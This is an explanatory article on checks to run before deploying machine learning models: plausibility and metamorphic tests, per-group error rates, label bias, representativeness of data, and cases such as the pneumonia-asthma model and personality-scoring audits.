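# Pre-deployment checks for machine learning systems: plausible outputs, representative data and inherited discrimination

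## What do ordinary tests check in a machine learning system, and what do they miss?

In machine learning, developers make software from examples rather than writing its rules themselves. They collect past cases, such as loan applications or medical scans, with their recorded answers, and run an algorithm that finds patterns linking the two. Companies and public bodies use the resulting models to shortlist job applicants, flag patients for extra care, transcribe speech and match faces. Before a model goes into service, its developers usually test that the software runs and that the model gives the recorded answer for most examples that were not used to train it. A model can pass both tests and still fail many of the people whose cases it handles.

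Three further checks address that gap. A plausibility check tests whether an output makes sense when nobody knows the right answer. A representativeness check compares the data with the target population, the people or cases the system will serve. A historical bias check looks for past unequal treatment that the data records and the model may have learned to repeat.

### Training and the held-out test set

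Most of the systems at issue are trained by supervised learning. Each training example has features, the inputs (such as an applicant's years of experience, qualifications and test scores), and a label, the recorded answer ("hired" or "not hired"). The training algorithm repeatedly runs the features through the model, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference.

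A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so its score on them means little. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the course text for a professional testing qualification, describes the standard remedy of dividing the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers compare versions and tune settings on the validation set. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it at the end to estimate how often the finished model is right. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels.

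Small mistakes can ruin this estimate. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, reproduces a demonstration on random noise, using 200 examples with 10,000 features each, where no model can really do better than chance. The programmer selects the 25 most promising features before splitting the data instead of after, and the measured accuracy is 76%.

### Testing without a specification

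Functional testing checks that software meets its specification by comparing outputs with expected outputs. *The software testing technical terms*, imbus's glossary for testers, describes it as checking whether a component or system "satisfies functional requirements". Kästner's example is a function that takes a date and returns the next one in the Gregorian calendar. Given 28 February 2027, it must return 1 March 2027. Any other answer is a bug, and no customer would accept a function that got 99% of dates right.

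Developers use machine learning for tasks such as spotting cancer in a scan because they cannot write down the rule, so training examples take the place of a specification. One wrong prediction is therefore no reason to reject a model, and 90% accuracy may be excellent or useless, depending on the task and how serious a mistake would be. Testers lack a known right answer for most inputs, which they call the oracle problem. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a learned model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which traditional testing does not examine, so a system can fail because of its data even when its code is correct.

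Much pre-deployment testing still concerns the code. Google's *Production ML systems*, a lesson for developers, describes tests of the input data, feature processing, the quality of each new model version, the servers, and whether the components work together. The quality test compares the new version with the previous one and with a fixed threshold. All these tests are worth doing, but none of them involves comparing groups of people or checking where the labels came from.

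### What a good test score assumes

A high score on a held-out test set is reassuring only if the labels are right, the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and the average matters more than the result for any one group. The score can stay high even when one of these conditions fails.

Ordinary tests score a model against labels that can be wrong. ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, remains the most widely reported test of image recognition. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators rechecked the images used for scoring and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, though the original scheme allowed only one answer, and 3.8% showed nothing from any category. A model that answered correctly on every mislabelled image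 would have lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when scored against the original labels.

On the new labels, scores rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained image models and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which take in both text and pictures. Part of the rise reflects easier marking, since the new scheme accepts any of several valid answers, but that does not obviously explain why the multimodal models gained so much more. A likely reason is that the image models had trained on ImageNet labels and learned some of the same mistakes that the old test counted as correct.

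Label errors can also be especially common in tests meant to be difficult. Benchmark builders often keep the examples that current models get wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 32% of the ImageNet photographs in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, have no correct label among the accepted answers. But for another, ImageNet-A, the figure was 10%, no worse than for ImageNet itself.

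When a model is used for decisions about people, the label is often someone's earlier decision. For example, "hired" records a manager's choice. If managers rejected good applicants from one group, the test set contains those rejections as correct answers, and a model scores higher by repeating them. More testing against the same labels cannot reveal this problem, called label bias, in which labels are systematically wrong to one group's disadvantage.

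Developers can also easily take for granted that test cases resemble real ones. They usually make the test set by splitting off a random part of the data they already have, so it shares whatever gaps that data has. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) distinguishes a model's perceived performance, its score on the test set, from its true performance over the whole population of interest. In genomics, for example, researchers have built many models mainly on data from people of European ancestry, and a test set from the same source cannot show how a model performs on anyone else. The score also comes out too high because the training and test data are incomplete in the same way.

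Kästner recounts a commonly told case in which a cancer model learned to use the scanner's identification number, which was embedded in every image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, and those patients' scans more often show cancer. The number predicted the label as well in the test set as in training, but it would presumably predict nothing in a hospital with other scanners. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on.

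### How an average hides a group

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases. One group makes up 95% of them, and the model is right for 95% of that group. For everyone else it is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 90.25% + 3.5% = 93.75%.

An overall accuracy of 93.75% gives a developer little cause for alarm, even though the error rate is 30% for the smaller group and 5% for the larger one. The smaller group's 500 members account for 150 of the 625 mistakes. If the model were wrong about all 500, overall accuracy would still be 90.25%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) explains that accuracy over a full sample is a weighted average, which the largest groups dominate.

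The remedy is to report accuracy for each group separately, which testers call slicing, but each group needs enough cases. In a test set of 1,000, the smaller group has 50 members, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The group's poor result lowers the overall score by 1.25 points, which is less than the overall score's own margin of error of about 1.5 points.

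Accuracy also combines different kinds of mistake into one number. Kästner describes a screening programme in which about one patient in 2,000 has cancer. A program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every case. Testers separate the kinds of mistake with a confusion matrix, which Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* sets out with predictions as rows and actual answers as columns. The table below does this for an invented hiring model and two groups, A and B, each with 200 applicants, of whom 80 are suitable.

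| | Actually suitable | Actually unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends** | True positives: 60 in A, 30 in B | False positives: 40 in A, 10 in B |
| **Model rejects** | False negatives: 20 in A, 50 in B | True negatives: 80 in A, 110 in B |

The model is right about 140 of the 200 applicants in each group, so its accuracy is 70% for both. Other rates from the same table come out very differently:

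- The selection rate is the share of a group that the model recommends, (true positives + false positives) / everyone. It is 50% in A and 20% in B.
- The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants that the model recommends, true positives / (true positives + false negatives). It is 75% in A and 37.5% in B.
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants that the model recommends, false positives / (false positives + true negatives). It is 33.3% in A and 8.3% in B.

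The system is half as likely to recommend a suitable applicant from group B as one from group A, but a report of accuracy by group would not show this difference. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) makes the same point about police facial recognition, where a false match and a missed match have quite different consequences.

These rates depend partly on a choice someone makes. Many models produce a score between 0 and 1, and a person sets the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Raising the threshold generally reduces true positives, false positives and the selection rate.

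Testers also have to decide which groups to compare. Schelter and Stoyanovich, in *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines*, imagine a data scientist, Ann, whose medical classifier meets her company's accuracy standard. On a closer look, she finds that it does worse for middle-aged women, a problem she would miss if she compared results by age alone or sex alone. Some failing groups match no recorded category. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an automated search found larger performance gaps than comparison by the usual recorded characteristics did. In one subgroup it found, the model marked nearly every patient as having an enlarged heart, with a true positive rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 98.3%.

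A gap in scores between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show a fault in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will generally perform better for some than for others, because the data differ between groups. If an illness is harder to detect in older patients, for example, a lower score for them may reflect that difficulty rather than a fault in the model.

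### Where the three checks fit, and who carries them out

A plausibility check needs no label, so testers can use it where labels are wrong or missing, and on inputs unlike anything in the test set. One version uses metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. A check of representativeness tests whether the test cases resemble cases in use. It also helps with the averaging problem, because it shows whether a group has enough cases to report its results separately. A check for historical bias examines the labels and the model's selection and error rates for each group. None of the three replaces the held-out test, which is the most direct estimate of how often a model agrees with the recorded labels.

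Developers do most of the testing, between collecting the data and releasing the system. In the workflow that Dussa-Zieger and colleagues teach, data scientists or engineers usually test the data before training and the finished model afterwards. The syllabus has separate units on bias, data representativeness and label correctness. Buyers need checks too. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes outsourced development and the assessment of ready-made models as very common in industry. A buyer can test a ready-made model before building it into a product. The intended users of ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification for testing AI systems, include outside auditors and regulators. Camacho notes that the European Union's AI Act makes validation a legal requirement within the conformity assessment.

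Practitioners pay more attention to accuracy than to bias or fairness. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in a model. Of 128 answers, about 19% concerned accuracy and related measures and about 6% concerned bias; fairness came up twice. Because the question also covered what practitioners should test, actual testing for bias may be rarer than these figures suggest. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) examined the tests in real projects and found bias and fairness among the least tested properties, with a share of 6% in recommendation systems and 5% in computer vision. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found the definitions of fairness hard to apply and had few tools suited to their work, which may explain why fairness is rarely tested.

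## How can an output be judged plausible when the right answer is unknown?

The oracle problem is the lack of a known right answer for most inputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) discusses three cases. A forecast cannot be checked until the event. A court that jails a suspect never learns whether that person would have offended again on bail. Chess programs play better than any human who might mark their moves. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) adds a more recent cause. A company can build a product on a ready-made language model without labelled data, so it usually has none for testing.

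Testers who don't know the right answer often know something about it, such as the limits it must fall within, how it must fit with other answers, or which way it should move when the input changes. Plausibility checks use this partial knowledge. They can show that something is wrong, but an output that passes them may still be wrong.

### Ranges, consistency and baselines

A range rule sets limits on a single value. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a predicted age at death cannot be below the patient's present age. Range rules also apply to inputs. Caruana, Lou and colleagues found, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), that 91% of the pneumonia patients in their data had a recorded heart rate of 0. The hospitals had entered 0 whenever staff did not measure the rate or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported predictions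 for rates in that range.

Range rules catch only gross errors. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann spoke only German to software that scores job applicants' English over the phone, and received a score for English competency. A range rule would pass any such score within the scale.

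A consistency rule compares several outputs. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If the model gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester cannot determine which from the rule alone.

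Fluri and colleagues applied such rules to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In the latter cases, about 180 positions, the program was badly wrong about at least one version of the board. Giving the program eight times as much search before each rating reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

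Testers can also compare a model with a much simpler method. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so always predicting survival is right about 89% of the time. A useful model has to beat that, and its average predicted risk should be close to 10.86%. For a stricter comparison, Caruana and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature one weight. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, while the logistic regression scored 0.843 and the best model 0.857.

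However, agreement with a baseline is weak evidence when both models learned from the same records. The logistic regression and the more complex models shared a dangerous mistake about asthma.

### Metamorphic relations and directional tests

In 1998 the computer scientists T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed testing programs through the outputs for related inputs. The tester writes down a metamorphic relation, which has the form

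if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S.

A check can require that whenever two inputs to a model f satisfy a relation R, their outputs satisfy a relation S, written R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂)). In Terragni's example, a program squares numbers, so if x₂ = −x₁, the two outputs must be equal. Someone who does not know the square of 8,317 can still run the program on 8,317 and −8,317 and report a fault if the results differ.

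To run a test, the tester picks a source input, changes it so that R holds, runs the model on both versions and checks whether S holds. No step needs a label, so one relation can be used for millions of tests. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the method.

Often S is simply equality. A paraphrased question should get the same answer, for example, and matched-pair tests for discrimination work the same way, changing only signs of group membership such as a name. In a directional test, S sets the direction in which the output may move. A lender might require that more debt never raises an applicant's credit score:

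if x₂ is x₁ with more debt and everything else equal, then f(x₂) ≤ f(x₁).

Suppose an applicant with £10,000 of debt scores 640. The tester raises the debt to £20,000, recalculates any feature that depends on it, such as the ratio of debt to income, and runs the model again. A score of 655 breaks the relation, even though the tester does not know what either score should have been.

Fluri and colleagues found failures of this kind in older language models. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, adding crimes to a suspect's criminal record sometimes made the model more likely to release the suspect. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

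### How many faults the relations catch

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) carried out the largest measurement of the method on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier research and put 36 of them into a testing program. Some relations add typing mistakes or an irrelevant sentence to the input, which should leave the answer unchanged, while others add a negation, which should change it.

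They tested the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now several generations behind. The models did four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things. For each task they drew 1,000 examples from a public dataset. This gave 561,267 tests, each pairing an original input with a changed version. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests on average.

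The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check the model's answer to each original input. The table gives the share of tests with each result; the shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Answer to the original input | Relation holds | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the label** | about 53% | about 11% |
| **Differs from the label** | about 27% | about 10% |

In 11% of tests, the relation revealed an apparent fault that comparison with the label did not. The answer to the original input was right, so the fault was probably in the answer to the changed input. In 27%, the relation held although the answer was wrong. About 37% of the answers were wrong, and the relations flagged just over a quarter of them. A model that gets a question wrong will often get a paraphrase wrong in the same way, and two matching wrong answers satisfy the relation.

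Both figures are too high. Three of the researchers checked more than 900 broken relations by hand and judged only about 62% to be real faults. If the same share held for the 11%, the true catches would come to about 7% of all tests. The relationship-naming task inflated the 27%, because several answers could be correct and the researchers had picked one at random as the label. In the other three tasks, missed wrong answers made up 13% to 23% of tests, but the relations still missed from about 70% to nearly 90% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Metamorphic tests take little effort to add to labelled tests, but they are a poor replacement for them.

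A test can also fail by chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing tests nine times, and only 28% failed on all ten runs. A tester who finds a broken relation should therefore repeat the test before reporting a fault.

### When the relation is wrong

Many of the false alarms came from the changes to the inputs. Under one relation, a misspelling should not alter the answer, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which made the question's meaning unclear. Others came from comparing the outputs, as when the program treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting answers about Charles I and Charles II, though both are true.

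A metamorphic relation can also suit one kind of output but not another. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". If the model can answer only "positive", "neutral" or "negative", its answer should stay the same. If it gives a score, the score could reasonably rise, and a test that requires identical outputs would wrongly report a fault.

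Some invalid relations look harmless. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, asked a language model whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels", and it correctly said yes. When they changed the premise to "My vehicle has four wheels", the model answered "unknown". That was also correct, since the vehicle might be a quad bike, but a test that expected the same answer after a small change of wording would count it as a failure.

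To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues derive their relations from the laws of logic. "All birds can fly" means the same as "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", so whatever follows from one must follow from the other. Their program changes the logical formula and then translates it back into English, so the main source of error is the translation. They tested six models on 3,091 pairs built this way and found inconsistent answers, with few false alarms in the sample they checked.

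Few relations outside logic and mathematics come with such a guarantee, so testers have to check that each one applies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose four conditions:

- The relation must have a basis in physics or in how the software works.
- The changed input must meet the relation's preconditions.
- Boundaries and outputs must keep their meaning after the change.
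- The permitted difference must be larger than the error of the measurement itself.

The main case is a neural network that predicts how fluid flows past a cylinder. If the tester mirrors the scene, the predicted flow should be mirrored too. The network failed this test on all ten frames tested, but the cylinder sat 7.2 mm off-centre and the grid of points was not symmetrical, so the failure might have come from the test. In a repeat on a symmetrical grid, where the relation holds exactly, the network failed all 18 runs, which showed that the network was at fault. Its median error in predicting the next step of the flow was only about 2%, so an ordinary accuracy test had given little sign of the problem.

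The fourth condition also ruled out testing whether fluid appeared or vanished. Neither should happen, but on this coarse grid even the reference data seemed to break that law, so a perfect model would have failed a test with a fixed limit. Li and colleagues instead checked only whether the network did much worse than the reference data.

When a model informs decisions about people, they may disagree about how its output should change with an input. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) showed seven data scientists a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay. Its score rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and then fell between 8% and 40%. The model would fail the directional test described above at the lowest debt levels. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience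 of repaying it. Two of those five removed the rise anyway, one of whom did not want the model "to punish people with no debt".

### Does the score survive an irrelevant change?

A stability test is a metamorphic relation in which small or irrelevant changes to the input should change the output little or not at all. Rhea and colleagues ran one on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products marketed as able to infer job applicants' personalities. They collected résumés and social media profiles from 94 graduate students in technical subjects and submitted them in different forms.

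They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two versions put the applicants in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Following a textbook on psychological measurement, they took 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

Crystal's scores changed when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, 0.91 for conscientiousness and 0.92 for steadiness, so two of the four traits fell below the minimum and none reached the desirable standard. Two applicants scored about 30 for steadiness from the plain text and about 60 from the PDF, while two others scored higher from the plain text. Because such changes largely cancelled out, the median scores hardly changed, and a comparison of averages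 would not have revealed the problem.

Humantic AI passed the file format test, with correlations of at least 0.98. It failed when the researchers added the applicant's LinkedIn URL to the résumé, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.69. They ran the two versions about four months apart, so changes to the product or the LinkedIn pages may explain some of the difference. But they also found that Humantic AI took information from the LinkedIn page whenever it found the URL. Crystal's scores also depended on the source. Its scores from a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile on the same day had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.53.

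An employer cannot sensibly rely on a personality score that depends on the résumé's file format. But Rhea and colleagues stress that stability does not make a score meaningful. A program that gave every applicant 50 out of 100 would pass any stability test. Crystal gave identical scores when the researchers submitted identical résumés a month later, but this does not show whether it measures personality.

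*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI résumé-screening systems. Several of those that seemed relatively free of bias could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. They treated groups alike partly because they barely distinguished between applicants. Testers therefore also need to check that the output changes when it should. For example, if they replace an accountant's work history with a chef's, the score for an accounting job should fall.

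### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

All the checks so far depend on someone thinking of the right rule in advance. An expert can also read what the model has learned and look for anything odd. The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a research project in the United States tried several kinds of machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The predictions were meant to let hospitals admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

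In a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This made no medical sense, but the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

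The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they were worried because they could not read the networks to find other mistakes like it. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

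Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which works out a separate score for each feature and adds them up:

total score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

A few terms combine two features. An expert can view each term as a graph. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total score)) turns the total score into a probability of death. The new model had the best AUC of the models tried, and its graph for asthma showed the old pattern.

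A held-out test could not have exposed the problem. Suppose the asthma term is −0.5 (an invented figure) and a patient is otherwise average. The baseline risk of 10.9% corresponds to a score of −2.1, so asthma lowers the score to −2.6 and the predicted risk to 6.9%. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so about 6.9% of them would have died, and the prediction would have been right. But the hospital needed to know how many would die if it sent them home, and the records could not show this because hospitals had rarely sent such patients home.

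Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model correct for actuarial purposes. A health insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, and the low figure is accurate for that purpose.

### What editing the model repairs

Wang and colleagues, whose team included physicians, built a tool for editing such models and used it to set this model's asthma term to zero. In the invented example, this raises the patient's predicted risk from 6.9% to the average of 10.9%. But asthma patients who do not get intensive care probably have above-average risk, so the edited figure is still too low. If the right term were +0.5, the risk would be 16.7%. Nobody knows the right term, and hospitals could not ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to measure it.

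The test set can't be used to choose the repair either. The prediction of 16.7% would count as a worse error than the original 6.9%, because the asthma patients in the test set did survive at the higher rate implied by 6.9%. Even when an edit doesn't conflict with the labels in this way, it barely changes overall accuracy. For example, the model's predicted risk dropped steeply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. When Wang and colleagues raised it to match slightly younger patients, accuracy fell by 0.0004.

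Removing asthma from the data and retraining would not reliably fix the problem. Caruana and colleagues point out that the remaining terms change when a correlated feature is removed. Some of the effect could move to wheezing, which is also in the records.

An edit also fixes only the problems someone has noticed. The 2015 graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers in the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that faster and more intensive treatment was again the cause, but had not confirmed it.

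Some odd shapes in a graph mean nothing. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data changes slightly. Caruana and colleagues trained 100 versions of the model on resampled data to see which features of the graphs were steady. The versions differed so much for the oldest patients that the drop in risk after 100 may have been due to chance. A small jump at 67 was steadier, and Caruana's team thought retirement or a change of insurance might explain it.

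### When the expert is wrong

Experts judge an output by what they already believe, so they can reject a correct result because it surprises them. Wang and colleagues also examined a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model placed the lowest risk at about five breaths a minute below the official normal rate, which looked like a mistake. They concluded that the model was right, because the official range for adults is 12 to 20 breaths a minute but healthy adults take 12 to 15.

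A wrong output is harder to catch when it matches what reviewers already believe. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma was dangerous. If a hiring model gives mothers lower scores, a manager who thinks mothers are less committed will see nothing odd in the result. Having several reviewers does not help if they all share that belief. Webster cites research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to notice bias in others and underestimate their own.

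Testers can reduce the problem by writing down what they expect before they see any outputs, which makes it harder to explain away a failure. Li and colleagues do this by filling in a card for each relation with its basis, the permitted difference and the cases it excludes. But reviewers can also write a prejudice they share onto the card, and outputs that contradict it will then fail the test.

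## What does it mean for data to represent the people a system will serve, and how is it measured?

A representativeness check examines the data instead of the outputs, so developers can run it before training. Most of the arithmetic is simple. Deciding what "representative" should mean is harder, because the word has several definitions and a dataset can meet one but not another.

Some people call data "representative" without defining the word. For *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading AI conferences in 2021. Twelve claimed that their data were representative without giving a reason.

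### Four definitions

Many people think of a representative sample as a miniature of the population, in which each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the population. If 20% of patients are over 65, then 20% of the records come from patients over 65. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this idea to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who in 1897 compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents. No sample can match its population in every respect, so someone has to choose which traits matter. A sample of 1,000 people can match a country by age, sex and region, but every added trait multiplies the number of combinations, until the proportional share for most combinations is less than one person.

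Survey statisticians often define a representative sample by how it was selected. Every member of the population must have a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample, but the chances need not be equal. Suppose a health survey picks one in 100 people over 65 and one in 400 younger people. The sample will contain too many older people, but researchers can correct for this by counting each older person as 100 people and each younger person as 400. In general, someone with selection probability π gets a weight of 1/π.

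Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, apply this approach to machine learning. They call training representative if, averaged over repeated draws, the model's prediction for any person is the same whether that person is in the test set or outside the sample. Errors on the test set can then stand in for errors on the people nobody sampled. Drawing the sample by simple random selection, and then the training set from it in the same way, guarantees this. Developers can rarely meet the condition, because they often work with what Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, call "found data". Someone else collected this data, and the developers had no control over how it was selected.

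A dataset can instead aim for coverage, which means that every relevant kind of person appears often enough for a model to learn about them, whatever their share of the population. A Nikon camera feature that warned photographers when someone had blinked classed many East Asian people's open eyes as closed. Asudeh and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of East Asian faces in the training data. In the papers that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read, coverage was a much more common aim than a miniature, appearing in 61% of papers compared with 14% at one conference, and 84% compared with 31% at the other.

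Finally, data can be representative for one stated purpose but not for others. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) report this view among some epidemiologists, who argue that a study of causes needs good control of other influences more than a sample that mirrors the public. Data that give a good estimate of how common a disease is may be poorly suited to a model that diagnoses it. The European Union's AI Act also ties the adequacy of test data to the system's intended purpose, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes.

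Technical standards do not agree on a definition either. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator plans to define representative data as data sampled from the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs, and treats completeness as a separate requirement. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, assesses representativeness through variety, dataset size, level of detail and the balance between outcomes. A developer can calculate size and level of detail without knowing anything about the patients the system will serve, so good results on those two measures are weak evidence that the data represent those patients.

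### Why matching a population and covering it pull apart

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the miniature with coverage using US census survey data from 2018. They trained simple models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from age, education, working hours, race and five other features. Their main data came from 195,665 working people in California, of whom 62.2% were White and 0.9% Native American.

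They set aside a fifth of the Californians for testing and drew different samples of 31,306 people from the rest. For the miniature, they divided people into 54 groups by age, sex and race and sampled each group in proportion to its size. For a coverage sample, they gave people with unusual combinations of features a higher chance of selection. They did this five times, setting aside a different fifth each time.

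| Training data | Average squared error in California | Gap in predicted income between White and Native American people (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 available people | 0.791 | 0.229 |
| Miniature | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Coverage sample | 0.832 | 0.164 |

With a fifth of the records, the miniature did almost as well as the full data, while the coverage sample had about 5% more error. An average over all Californians depends mostly on common kinds of people, and the coverage sample left out many of their records to make room for rarer kinds.

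The coverage sample reduced the gap in predicted income between the two groups by about a third. The groups' actual incomes also differ, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. A measure that accounts for actual incomes also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, but both values are very small.

The result reversed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The coverage sample gave lower error in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. A likely reason is that people who are rare in California are more common elsewhere. A miniature therefore suits a developer who knows the target population and cares about average error, while coverage gives some protection when the population may change or when small groups matter in their own right.

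Coverage methods can also miss the groups they are meant to help. The method in the table looks for unusual records, so it finds a marginalised group only if the group's recorded features set it apart. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tried picking people who differ as much as possible from one another. This lowered accuracy by only about 1% compared with the miniature, but it narrowed the income gap much less, to 0.214.

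Developers can pursue both aims by using different data for training and testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why proportions matter in a test set. Suppose a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Neither score is right for Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the accuracy would be 90.7%.

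A test set that matches the population's proportions can still contain too few members of a small group to measure the system's error rate for that group. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) therefore lets developers add extra rare cases if they report the results for those cases separately. It also requires them not to present the overall score as typical of the general population unless they adjust for how common those cases are.

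Not everyone agrees that training data need to be representative. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a working group drawn largely from aviation, rail and car companies, considered in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* whether to require only the test set to be representative. They remained divided, partly because under that rule developers would discover weak training data late, when it costs more to fix.

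### Representative of whom?

"Representative" also has a political sense, in which a representative stands for other people, often by being like them. Chasalow and Levy argue that people easily conflate the two senses. In the 1930s and 1940s, the pollster George Gallup promoted his surveys both as science and as a voice for ordinary people. Yet his early polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. One historian attributes this partly to the pollsters' ideas of what a voter should be.

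Making a sample more like a population can reduce the part its members play in it. From the 1860s, American farmers volunteered as crop reporters, and the government valued them for their judgement and public spirit. Officials later turned to random sampling because the reports were inaccurate. The new sample was more like the farming population, but the change ended the long relationships through which farmers had taken part. Similarly, a hospital's data may match its patients on every recorded trait while those patients have no say in how the hospital uses it.

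Both senses require specifying whom the data should represent. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wrote that they had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also wanted one with a small Black and foreign-born population, and they left Black residents out of their results. Many readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country, although the Lynds had chosen the population it described partly for its simplicity.

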